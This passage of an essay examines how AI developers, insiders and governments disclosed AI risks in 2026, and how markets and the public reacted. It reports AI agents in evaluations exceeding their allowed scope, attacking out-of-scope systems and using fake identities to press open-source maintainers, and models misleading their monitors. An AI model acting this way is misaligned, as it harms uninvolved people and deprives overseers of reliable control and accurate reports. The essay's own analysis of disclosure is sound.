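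On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model by at least six weeks, and called for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). Anthropic had told Axios of a pretraining delay before the Axios report appeared, so the report did not cause the delay, though it may have affected when Amodei spoke.

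Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of Congress on 3 January. A subpoena could help employees who want to talk, because a confidentiality agreement generally can't stop them from answering it.

### How it compares with *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors. It is a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop. In it, the safety team at a company called OpenBrain finds signs that the company's secret model, Agent-4, is working against its makers. A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public is furious.

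| | *AI 2027* | The Axios report |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the story | October 2027 | 24 November 2026 |
| Source | One leaked memo | More than two dozen people |
| Evidence | Warning signs in one model, and test results | Descriptions of several models' behaviour, without figures |
| What the public already knew | Little about the secret model | The Hugging Face attack, other incidents and the chief executives' own warnings |
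| Response in Washington | Congress issues subpoenas, and officials join a committee that oversees the company | Members of Congress call for testimony and faster action |

The scenario correctly predicted that insiders would go to the press about an unreleased model whose reasoning they couldn't trust, though this happened almost a year earlier than in the story. It overestimated how secretive the companies would be. In the story, OpenBrain's evidence reaches the public only through a leak, but OpenAI itself published the test in which a monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors. That may be one reason the Axios report caused less of a shock than the fictional memo, and another is that the report included no documents.

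The largest difference is what the insiders knew. Those who wrote the memo had evidence that a particular model was plotting against them, while Axios' sources described models that cheat and mislead their monitors. That behavior is worrying, but it doesn't establish that any model has a long-term plan.

### Whether to speak

There are some good arguments for confidentiality. A description of how a model evades its monitor could help attackers or teach other models the same trick. Leaks can also damage safety work directly. The three researchers OpenAI fired complained that an article in The Information about new designs that would be harder to monitor had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. A company that fears leaks may also show its test results to fewer people, leaving fewer people who can spot a problem. An employee who sees only part of the company may not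 know that another team has already fixed the fault.

Confidential reporting channels leave large gaps. The public gets no report on internal models, the law protects only some employees, and the managers who receive a complaint often own shares that would lose value if the complaint became public. Press coverage led OpenAI to change its exit agreements after the law had failed to do so.

An employee can avoid most of the harm by telling the public about the danger and giving the details only to officials. Saying "Larkfield's system card leaves out tests in which the model faked its logs" would not help an attacker, and the claim is specific enough that Larkfield would have to confirm or deny it. But the engineer would probably breach her confidentiality agreement by saying it. Coxon could tell the world, without revealing any test results, that AI might kill everyone. Confidentiality agreements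 therefore encourage people to share broad opinions rather than facts that outsiders could check. Public warnings would be more useful if a law protected narrow ones made after other routes had failed.

### Judging an anonymous warning

Readers do best to start by splitting the story into separate claims, since a source who has seen a test may only be guessing about the chief executive's motives. For each claim, they can then check whether the sources were in a position to know, whether they found out independently, and whether any named person or published document supports them.

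The number of sources matters less than whether they are independent. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and an employee would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, perhaps after misreading a result. One such source should raise the reader's estimate to 33%. Five who learned of it separately should raise it to 89%, but five who all heard it in the same meeting should leave it close to 33%. Readers can't tell which group Mills's sources more closely resemble.

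Reporters also look for people with something to say. Two dozen worried employees, out of the thousands at the two companies, can't show what most of their colleagues think.

| Claim in the Axios report | Other support | How far to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models are far stronger than public ones | Mathematical results from unreleased models | Very likely when the sources spoke, though the size of the gap is unclear |
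| Some models hide their reasoning or mislead monitors | OpenAI's Astra tests, and the fired researchers' statement that monitorability "is degrading" | Likely, but nobody has published how often it happens |
| The models are difficult or impossible to control in tests | Break-ins that both companies have disclosed | "Difficult" is well supported, "impossible" is not |
| Many employees think the models are unsafe to release | Public warnings by Coxon, Robinson and Hubinger about AI development in general | Some clearly do, but only a survey could show how many |
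| Executives will choose profits over safety | Robinson's essay supports the fear, while both companies' delays count against it | A prediction that nobody can confirm yet |

The second and third rows are enough to justify asking both companies for their figures, even if a reader doubts the others. A legislator could ask how many test runs the companies reviewed, in how many a model misled its monitor, and how often staff noticed only afterwards. The companies could give a regulator those numbers without revealing how any model misled its monitor.

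## What governments say and hold back

Some governments know things about frontier models that the public does not. Their testers can use a model before its release and, unlike ordinary customers, can have safeguards switched off. California and the European Union receive confidential filings. Intelligence agencies may also know something about foreign models, though they publish almost none of it.

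This access can let testers find serious problems. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI described the flaws publicly in September.

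Officials have reasons to warn the public, because people can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of, and voters will blame a government that knew and kept quiet. They also have reasons to reassure people, especially if they have promised that AI will bring growth. Sometimes they have reasons to say nothing, because a warning can reveal how an intelligence agency got its information, and a testing institute that depends on voluntary agreements may lose access to a developer's models if it embarrasses the developer.

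Government departments can also contradict each other. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), records that on 1 September US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios "we trust Anthropic". Two days later, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael said the company was still a "supply chain risk" for defence. Both men may have been describing their own department's dealings with Anthropic, but the public learned little about whether its models were safe.

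### Britain publishes measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its test results, even when they are embarrassing. Its *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents in an AISI test had targeted real people on the internet. AISI had set seven models a hacking exercise in simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents live internet access and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to see the most the models could do.

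In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. This implies that Mythos 5 broke the limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and used, which makes the comparison less reliable.

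AISI admitted several mistakes. It had considered open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and errors in some instructions led agents to believe they couldn't complete the task within its limits. AISI's post did not name the open-source project or its maintainers, which protected people who had done nothing wrong.

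OpenAI's own account adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had written that nobody specifically told the agents not to use their internet access in this way. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only AISI's would probably think the instructions were vaguer than they were.

The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of publicising similar incidents to show off their models. That suspicion applies less to AISI, which has no model to sell, though a testing institute does benefit if people think its work is urgent.

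AISI's second report, on 28 September, covered GPT-6 Astra. AISI had tested the model in a simulation before its release, again without the cyber classifiers. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

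These results were an important addition to OpenAI's own test, in which Astra had never attacked a neighbouring system. AISI cautioned that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI also thought similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation, although OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it.

OpenAI had released Astra 25 days earlier. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI described the outside evaluators' findings in the system card but left them out of the launch announcement. AISI may have needed the extra weeks to finish its analysis. Still, although a government body already had much of the evidence, the first customers had to find the warning in a long system card written by the company selling the model.

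### The White House offers reassurance

President Trump has mostly told the public there is no need to slow down. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he promised to "never stifle" a technology he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI*.

Trump's main argument is that AI is a race with China that only one country will win, so a slowdown would give away America's lead. He also argues that AI companies understand that they have to police themselves, and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation. His vice-president, JD Vance, took a similar position in 2025, telling a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (Hindustan Times' *Tech giants back Donald Trump's call for AI deregulation*).

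The argument about China is serious because, if American restraint let Chinese companies build the strongest models first, the safety of those models would depend on rules that Americans can't influence. But Trump also said the United States was "leading by a lot", and a country with a large lead can accept some delay and stay ahead. The FBI usually investigates after a crime, and prosecutors may struggle to charge anyone when an AI agent hacks a hospital without being told to.

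On the day of his "never stifle" promise, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he prefers to artificial intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign. The accord is one page long, and each company commits to four things:

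- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

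None of the four commitments involves publishing anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the public would learn the findings only if the company chose to release them. The signatories nevertheless wrote that these steps would give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". Illinois's audit law is better in this respect, at least in its engrossed version, because it would require companies to publish a summary and a redacted report.

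The accord was faster than a law would have been, and employees, investors and reporters can hold the companies to a promise their leaders signed on camera. But the signatories and their host disagreed about how much it had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

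That same afternoon, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should reach the board committee, but outsiders would need another leak to find out whether they had.

### Australia discloses harm to its own systems

A government that has been the victim of an incident can speak more freely than one that has only tested a model. It has its own logs and emails, so it doesn't need a developer's permission to publish them. When Anthony Albanese told Australians about the Medicare breach in September, he criticised OpenAI by name for its delay.

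Albanese had political reasons to speak this way. Criticising a foreign company carries little political risk for an Australian prime minister, and the breach helped his case for an AI safety law. The messages his government later tabled in parliament are more convincing evidence of openness, because they showed how slowly its own staff had handled OpenAI's warning.

Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. Announcing a breach shows other attackers that the system was weak, and may frighten people whose records were never at risk. According to OpenAI, the government of New South Wales already knew about another hack, but the public learned of it from the company.

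### Private warnings

Officials can also warn a few people who are able to act and tell everyone else later, or never. In the best-known example of 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to discuss Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cited unnamed people who said the officials wanted to make sure banks were taking precautions.

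Reuters had two sources of its own for the meeting, and Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed it on Fox News. He said Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

The guest list for Bessent and Powell's meeting with bank executives about Mythos comes from anonymous sources, who named the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo (OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*). They said Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, though his bank was already a partner in Project Glasswing and had access to the model. Most of the executives were in Washington for another meeting, so "summoned" may overstate what happened. Nobody has published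 a record of what Bessent and Powell told them.

Two months later, Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that stronger models had increased banks' fears of an outage that would stop them from sending money. That would explain the Treasury's interest in a model that finds software flaws.

The private briefing favoured a few large banks. Anthropic announced the model publicly that day, but small banks didn't hear from the country's two most senior financial officials that they should act. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* uses the meeting as a case study for a formal procedure. Even a simple one would help, such as requiring officials to record whom they invited and send the same advice to the rest of the industry within a day or two.

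Banks may also hesitate to give information to the government. The Trump administration later created a hub called Gold Eagle, where banks can share details of software flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that reports its flaws there could face regulators or lawsuits.

Legislators also get private warnings. In July 2023 the US Senate held its first classified briefing on AI for all senators, with intelligence and defence officials. Senators at such a briefing can question officials about secrets and then vote with better information, but they can't repeat the answers to voters, who therefore can't judge whether the vote was sensible. Officials also decide what the briefing covers, and may leave out information that would weaken the case for their policy.

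Governments can also warn each other. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Suppose an agent belonging to Larkfield, the invented developer, breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese officials might think the US government is attacking. If American officials quickly told them in private that the agent belongs to a company, which has shut it down, that could prevent retaliation while both sides check the facts.

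China would have to believe the message, but a government that really was attacking the port would have reason to send the same one. The channel would be more useful if the sender also gave logs or technical details that the recipient could compare with its own. Trump did little to build trust when he told reporters that he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading".

### The CDC's advice, applied to a British statement

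Officials who have to announce bad news can use existing guidance. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed *crisis and emergency risk communication* after the anthrax letters of 2001, and it has six principles:

1. Be first, because people tend to trust the first account they hear.
2. Be right, which includes saying what you don't know and how you're trying to find out.
3. Be credible, by not hiding or softening the truth.
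4. Express empathy for the people the crisis has hurt or frightened.
5. Promote action, because people are calmer when they have something useful to do.
6. Show respect, especially to people who feel vulnerable.

The CDC wrote these principles mainly for disease outbreaks and disasters. A government talking about AI has to be more careful about details, because attackers can read what it publishes. Health agencies also don't usually cause outbreaks, whereas AISI's own test led to its July incident. The table applies the principles to sentences from AISI's statement about the incident.

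| What AISI wrote | Principle | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| "On 28th July 2026, AISI's Security Team detected unusual data transfers" | Be first | Well. It published within about eight days and told GitHub, the platform involved, beforehand |
| "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts" | Be right | Well. Readers know what ten bad runs can't establish |
| "our investigations have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm" | Be right | Fairly well, but AISI mentioned only much further down that some actions had a "limited real-world effect" |
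| "This incident occurred in a controlled evaluation" | Be credible | Poorly. The agents had reached real people on the live internet |
| "AISI is a capable organisation with strong safety practices" | Be credible | Poorly. Readers can judge that for themselves from its account of its errors |
| "We have also contacted other affected parties" | Express empathy, show respect | Partly. AISI told them, but did not publicly apologise to the people its agents had tried to deceive |
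| "make cyber a board-level responsibility" | Promote action | Partly. A company director could act on this, but not a volunteer who maintains free software |

By 5 August, when Willison (2026) quoted from the technical report, the dates, the number of runs and the main uncertainties were public. Most developers had published much less a week after discovering an incident. AISI's weak sentences were mostly attempts to protect its reputation.

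AISI could have replaced the two reassuring statements with something like this: "Our agents tried to deceive people who maintain free software. We are sorry. If a stranger pressed you to approve new code between 25 and 28 July, please don't run it, and contact us so that we can check whether it came from our test." This would have told the people most affected what to do, without helping an attacker.

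AISI also kept reporting after the first news had passed. On 1 October it published an update on the security of its tests, and on 23 October it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The CDC's principles are most often applied to the first announcement, but readers also need later announcements to find out whether an agency kept its promises.

### When secrecy is justified, and when it isn't

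Security is the clearest reason for secrecy. CAISI was right not to announce the flaws in ChatGPT Agent as soon as it found them. The product was already on sale, only OpenAI could repair it, and a public warning would have alerted attackers to flaws they could exploit. OpenAI described the flaws publicly about two months later.

Protecting markets is a weaker reason for secrecy, but it has some merit. If a Treasury Secretary said on television that hackers might stop the country's payments, he could cause the rush to withdraw money that he was trying to prevent, so Bessent had a good reason to speak to the banks first. But reporters had the story by 9 April, two days later, and Deb, in *What happened at Bessent-Powell talks?*, noted that officials had still issued no formal statement. The public therefore learned that the government was alarmed but not what to do about it, which is roughly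 the result that secrecy was supposed to avoid.

Diplomacy can require secrecy for longer. Chinese officials are unlikely to admit to a dangerous accident through the new channel if they expect the White House to publish it the next morning. The public may never learn how many messages either side sends, or whether the channel works. The two governments could publish a yearly count of messages without revealing any incident, although even that might embarrass whichever side reported more.

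The case for openness is strongest when many people need to prepare. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

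The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but that doesn't prove it always succeeds. A model with a 78% chance of success in each run would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the true rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%. Real networks could be harder to attack, because Zero Energy had no security staff fighting back and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could also be easier, since many companies have weaker defences.

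The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published a warning alongside the results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He advised organisations to take steps such as fixing flaws within hours instead of days and disconnecting old systems that they can't monitor or repair (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). A private briefing could not have reached everyone who needed this advice, and attackers would have learned little from the public warning because OpenAI had already told the public how good these models were at hacking.

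Consent is another reason for openness. The software maintainers whom AISI's agents tried to deceive in July hadn't agreed to take part in a government test. Publishing the incident couldn't undo that, but it lets voters and Parliament decide whether AISI should connect such agents to the internet at all. They couldn't have done so if AISI had reported only to ministers.

Trust is harder to measure. A government that publishes bad news may at first look less competent than one that hides it, and may never get credit for its honesty. But people are more likely to believe the NCSC when it calls a danger limited if they have also heard it call other dangers serious. They have less reason to believe Trump's assurances, because he has rarely said anything else in public about AI's dangers.

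Officials can decide separately what to publish, what to share privately and what to keep confidential. On 7 April the Treasury could have briefed the large banks in the morning, kept any unfixed flaws confidential, and that afternoon sent every bank in the country a page of advice on installing updates faster and testing backups. Thousands of smaller banks would have had the same instructions as Citigroup, and reporters could have quoted an official document instead of two anonymous sources.

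## How markets, the public and lawmakers react

Companies and officials who keep quiet about a danger often argue that the news would frighten investors, alarm the public or push lawmakers into bad decisions. Events in 2026 and research on earlier disasters give some evidence of how often these reactions occur.

### How a small event becomes a large one

*The Social Amplification of Risk*, published in 1988 by Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and five colleagues, tries to explain why some events that do little direct harm have major consequences, while some deadly hazards attract little attention. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, yet it led to stricter regulation and years of opposition to nuclear power. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes, causes thousands of cancer deaths a year and rarely makes the news.

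In the first stage of their framework, news of an event passes through "amplification stations", such as scientists, reporters, government agencies, campaigners and friends. Each selects some facts and adds an interpretation. Kasperson and his colleagues expected a message to grow stronger if there was a lot of it, if experts disputed it, if it was dramatic, or if its words had frightening associations. In the second stage, people act on what they have heard by selling shares, avoiding a product or demanding a law. These actions do harm of their own, which can spread to companies and industries that had nothing to do with the event.

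The Mythos leak followed this path quite closely. A draft blog post reached a magazine, then the financial press, then brokers and investors, who sold shares in companies that had no part in the leak. An OECD database entry later listed the fall in those companies' share prices among the leak's effects.

The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected at the time that the amplifier metaphor implies a true signal, which experts hear and the public distorts. Experts can be wrong too, and an accident may be real evidence of how well a company is run. The framework is also better at describing a reaction afterwards than at predicting one, since it allows for public concern to be either amplified or dampened.

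### Does the public panic?

Sociologists who study disasters use "panic" to mean selfish or irrational behaviour, such as trampling other people to escape when there is time to leave safely. Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying disasters around 1950, found that such behaviour was rare. Most people look for information, check it with others and help those near them.

On 13 January 2018, an emergency message mistakenly told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state took 38 minutes to correct it. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed thousands of Twitter posts from that day. During the alarm, people tried to make sense of the message, passed it on, looked for confirmation and expressed fear. After the correction, they complained that they had not known what to do and said they no longer trusted the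 authorities. People were angry mostly about the poor instructions and the slow correction, much like Australia's complaint about the Medicare breach.

Officials nevertheless expect panic. John Drury, David Novelli and Clifford Stott surveyed British police officers, safety professionals, stewards at sports events and members of the public for a 2013 paper. Respondents tended to believe in mass panic, though they also believed that crowds are resilient in emergencies. Those who expected people to behave badly were more likely to favour controlling the crowd over informing it.

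The belief that the public will overreact can do harm. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that it may lead people in power to overreact themselves. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looting. Many of the reports of violence at the time were exaggerated or false.

An important exception is a run, when people rush to withdraw money or buy supplies. Each of them may be acting sensibly, because whoever waits could find nothing left. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023. In May 2021, after criminals hacked Colonial Pipeline, drivers in the south-eastern United States bought so much petrol that thousands of filling stations ran out. Scott Bessent's fear of alarming bank customers was therefore more reasonable than a general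 fear of panic. But a run starts because people expect others to run, so officials can make one less likely by explaining what would still work. A statement about a hacking risk to payments could say that deposits are insured and that banks have tested their backups.

No reported bank run followed the news about Mythos. Investors did sell shares, which is the reaction that outsiders can measure most easily.

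### Cybersecurity shares after the leak and the announcement

Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in the spring of 2026, so news about the company mostly affected other companies' shares. Investors feared that a model able to find software flaws would take business from security software companies. The table compares three days when those companies' shares fell.

| Company | 23 February, after a product launch | 27 March, after the leak | 9 April, two days after the Mythos announcement |
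|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | About −11% | −5.4% | −7.5% |
| Zscaler | About −11% | −5.6% | −11.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −5% | −5.5% | −3.9% |

The March figures are from Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026) and show prices at 15:15 GMT, with most of the New York trading day left. The April figures are closing prices from CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

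The February launch was a preview of Claude Code Security, an Anthropic feature that scans programs for flaws and suggests repairs. It involved no secret or safety warning. Shares in CrowdStrike and Zscaler still fell further that day than on the day of the leak, and IBM fell more than 13% after Anthropic claimed that Claude could quickly modernise old business software, as Quinn reported in *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*. This suggests that investors were mainly worried about competition, since they reacted to a leak and to a planned announcement in much the same way as they had to a new product.

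To isolate the effect of the leak, an analyst first has to remove the movement of the whole market. The simplest *market-adjusted return* is

abnormal return = return on the share − return on the market

For CrowdStrike on 27 March, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Options Analysis Suite's *CRWD Options History* (2026) gives a price of $392.33 on 26 March and $369.95 on 27 March. These differ slightly from official closing prices, so the result is approximate.
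2. The share's return was (369.95 − 392.33) ÷ 392.33, or −5.7%.
3. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.7% that day, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026).
4. The abnormal return was −5.7% − (−1.7%), or −4.0%.

So the market's fall can account for nearly a third of CrowdStrike's drop. The true fraction may be larger, because technology stocks often swing more than the index. If CrowdStrike usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market (an assumed figure), its expected return was about −2.5% and its abnormal return was about −3.2%.

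A fall of that size is also fairly common for CrowdStrike. Its shares had moved by more than 5% on 13 days in the previous year, according to Barchart. They had fallen by roughly 5% on 24 March, two days before the leak became public. By 31 March they were back within 1% of their price before the leak.

Adjusting for the market makes the April fall look larger. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, was up about 0.7% during the day on 9 April, according to Webull. CrowdStrike's abnormal return was therefore around −8.2%, about twice the figure for the leak. But software shares in general did badly that day, with the software fund IGV down 3.9%, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026). CrowdStrike fell 3.6 percentage points more than that fund, Zscaler fell 7.5 points more, and Palo Alto Networks did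 no worse than the fund.

Neither comparison is clearly the right one. If investors sold all kinds of software because of Mythos, subtracting the fund's fall removes part of the effect an analyst wants to measure. If they sold software for other reasons, leaving it in blames Mythos for too much. Several other events could have moved prices:

- On 27 March investors were worried about the war with Iran and rising oil prices. The S&P 500 was finishing its fifth losing week in a row, and the Nasdaq 100 closed more than 10% below its peak for the first time since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Sinks Into Correction as Big Tech Keeps Falling* (2026).
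- On 6 April CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it might buy back another $500 million of its own shares. This may have raised the price from which the shares fell three days later.
- On 9 April the broker BTIG stopped recommending Zscaler, citing weak demand and possible competition. That may explain much of why Zscaler did worst.
- The same day, investors were again worried about private credit, meaning loans from funds instead of banks. Chauhan and Carew (2026), in *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears*, quoted a strategist who named this alongside AI.

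The two-day delay in April is also odd. Anthropic had published its claims on 7 April, so investors who sold on 9 April were reacting either to something else or to other people's interpretations of the claims. Some of those interpretations came from brokers. Evercore, which Kasperson and his colleagues would have called an amplification station, warned in a note that Mythos could put lasting pressure on the sector. Cloudflare then fell more than 11% during the day and closed 8.6% down.

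Other brokers tried to calm investors. On the day of the leak, Berenberg pointed out that Claude's existing security features helped programmers avoid mistakes in new code, work that accounts for about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. It thought the news was bad for a few companies that specialize in finding flaws, such as Tenable, but called the wider sell-off "harsh".

Berenberg was mostly right. In May, CrowdStrike's shares rose 64% and Palo Alto's rose 57%, the best month ever for each, according to Bloomberg's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026). Investors had decided that dangerous AI would make customers buy more security software. Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities said, "People came to their senses," in the version of the article that Advisor Perspectives carried (2026).

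The recovery was uneven. By early June the cybersecurity fund BUG was up 23% for the year, only slightly more than the Nasdaq 100, and over a third of its 30 companies were still down. Zscaler's shares fell 32% in one day in late May after a weak sales forecast, nearly three times their fall on 9 April. Selling CrowdStrike because of Mythos was an expensive mistake, but selling Zscaler avoided a larger loss later, much of it caused by the forecast.

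CrowdStrike's shares fell 5.6% on 2 September, the day after OpenAI declared that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. The timing makes it easy to blame the disclosure, but some investors may just have been taking profits. The shares had roughly doubled since January and had reached a record two days before the fall, according to Weiss Ratings' *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (CRWD) Down 5.6%* (2026).

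### What happens across many announcements

Studies that average over many companies or dates find smaller market reactions. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined 31 companies around 24 February 2026, when investors were reacting to claims that AI could take over work on old business systems. Eight were vendors that service such systems, 16 were financial companies that rely on them, and seven were other technology companies included for comparison. From 23 to 25 February, the vendors' abnormal returns averaged close to zero, and the financial companies' were somewhat lower.

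Trading in the vendors' shares was about twice its normal level, but trading in the comparison group also doubled, so the extra activity was not specific to the vendors. The news had got investors' attention, but they disagreed about what it meant, and buyers roughly balanced sellers. With only eight vendors, the average could easily hide a real effect on one or two of them.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of frontier models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Around those dates, shares that tend to rise with AI news did better than shares that don't. A new model therefore usually helps one group of investors even when it hurts another. The study covers releases, and investors might respond differently to a warning or an accident.

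Prices moved modestly after the leak, and mostly temporarily, while a routine product launch caused larger movements. This evidence gives developers little reason to delay a warning to protect markets. They should worry more about giving some investors the news before others.

### Survey experiments and polls

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, fraud and lost jobs. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, then asked how worried participants were about various dangers.

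Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern throughout.

Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance and used large samples, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But their experiment addresses a narrower question than the critics asked. Survey respondents can say they are very concerned about both kinds of risk, while legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. Reading a few headlines is also different from hearing warnings every week for a year. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that one kind of worry pushes out the other in people's minds, but weak evidence about whether it does so in politics.

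In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 5,780 people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without an indication of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust in the figures and their source only slightly. A vague statement that the figure might be higher or lower lowered trust more. A developer that writes "between 5% and 15% of runs" therefore gives readers more information than one that writes "some runs", and is likely to lose less trust.

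Repeated polls can show how opinion changes outside an experiment. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

The large rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In those months ChatGPT became widely known, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The poll can't separate the effects of these two events. Warnings continued over the next two years, but the figure barely changed.

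The 2025 poll is a useful baseline for judging how the incidents of summer 2026 affected public concern. But between July and November 2026 Americans heard about the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's share listing and an election, so a pollster who found more concern at the end of that period could not attribute it to any one of them.

Small changes may also be noise. If 50% of 1,000 people are concerned in one poll and 54% of another 1,000 in the next, the standard error of the difference is

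√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The 95% margin of error for the change between the two polls is about 4.4 points, so a four-point rise could be chance. With 5,000 people in each poll, the margin falls to about two points, and the same rise would probably be real. The comparison also requires both polls to ask the same question, since "Are you worried about AI?" and "Does AI make you more concerned than excited?" can get very different answers.

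### Do people stop listening?

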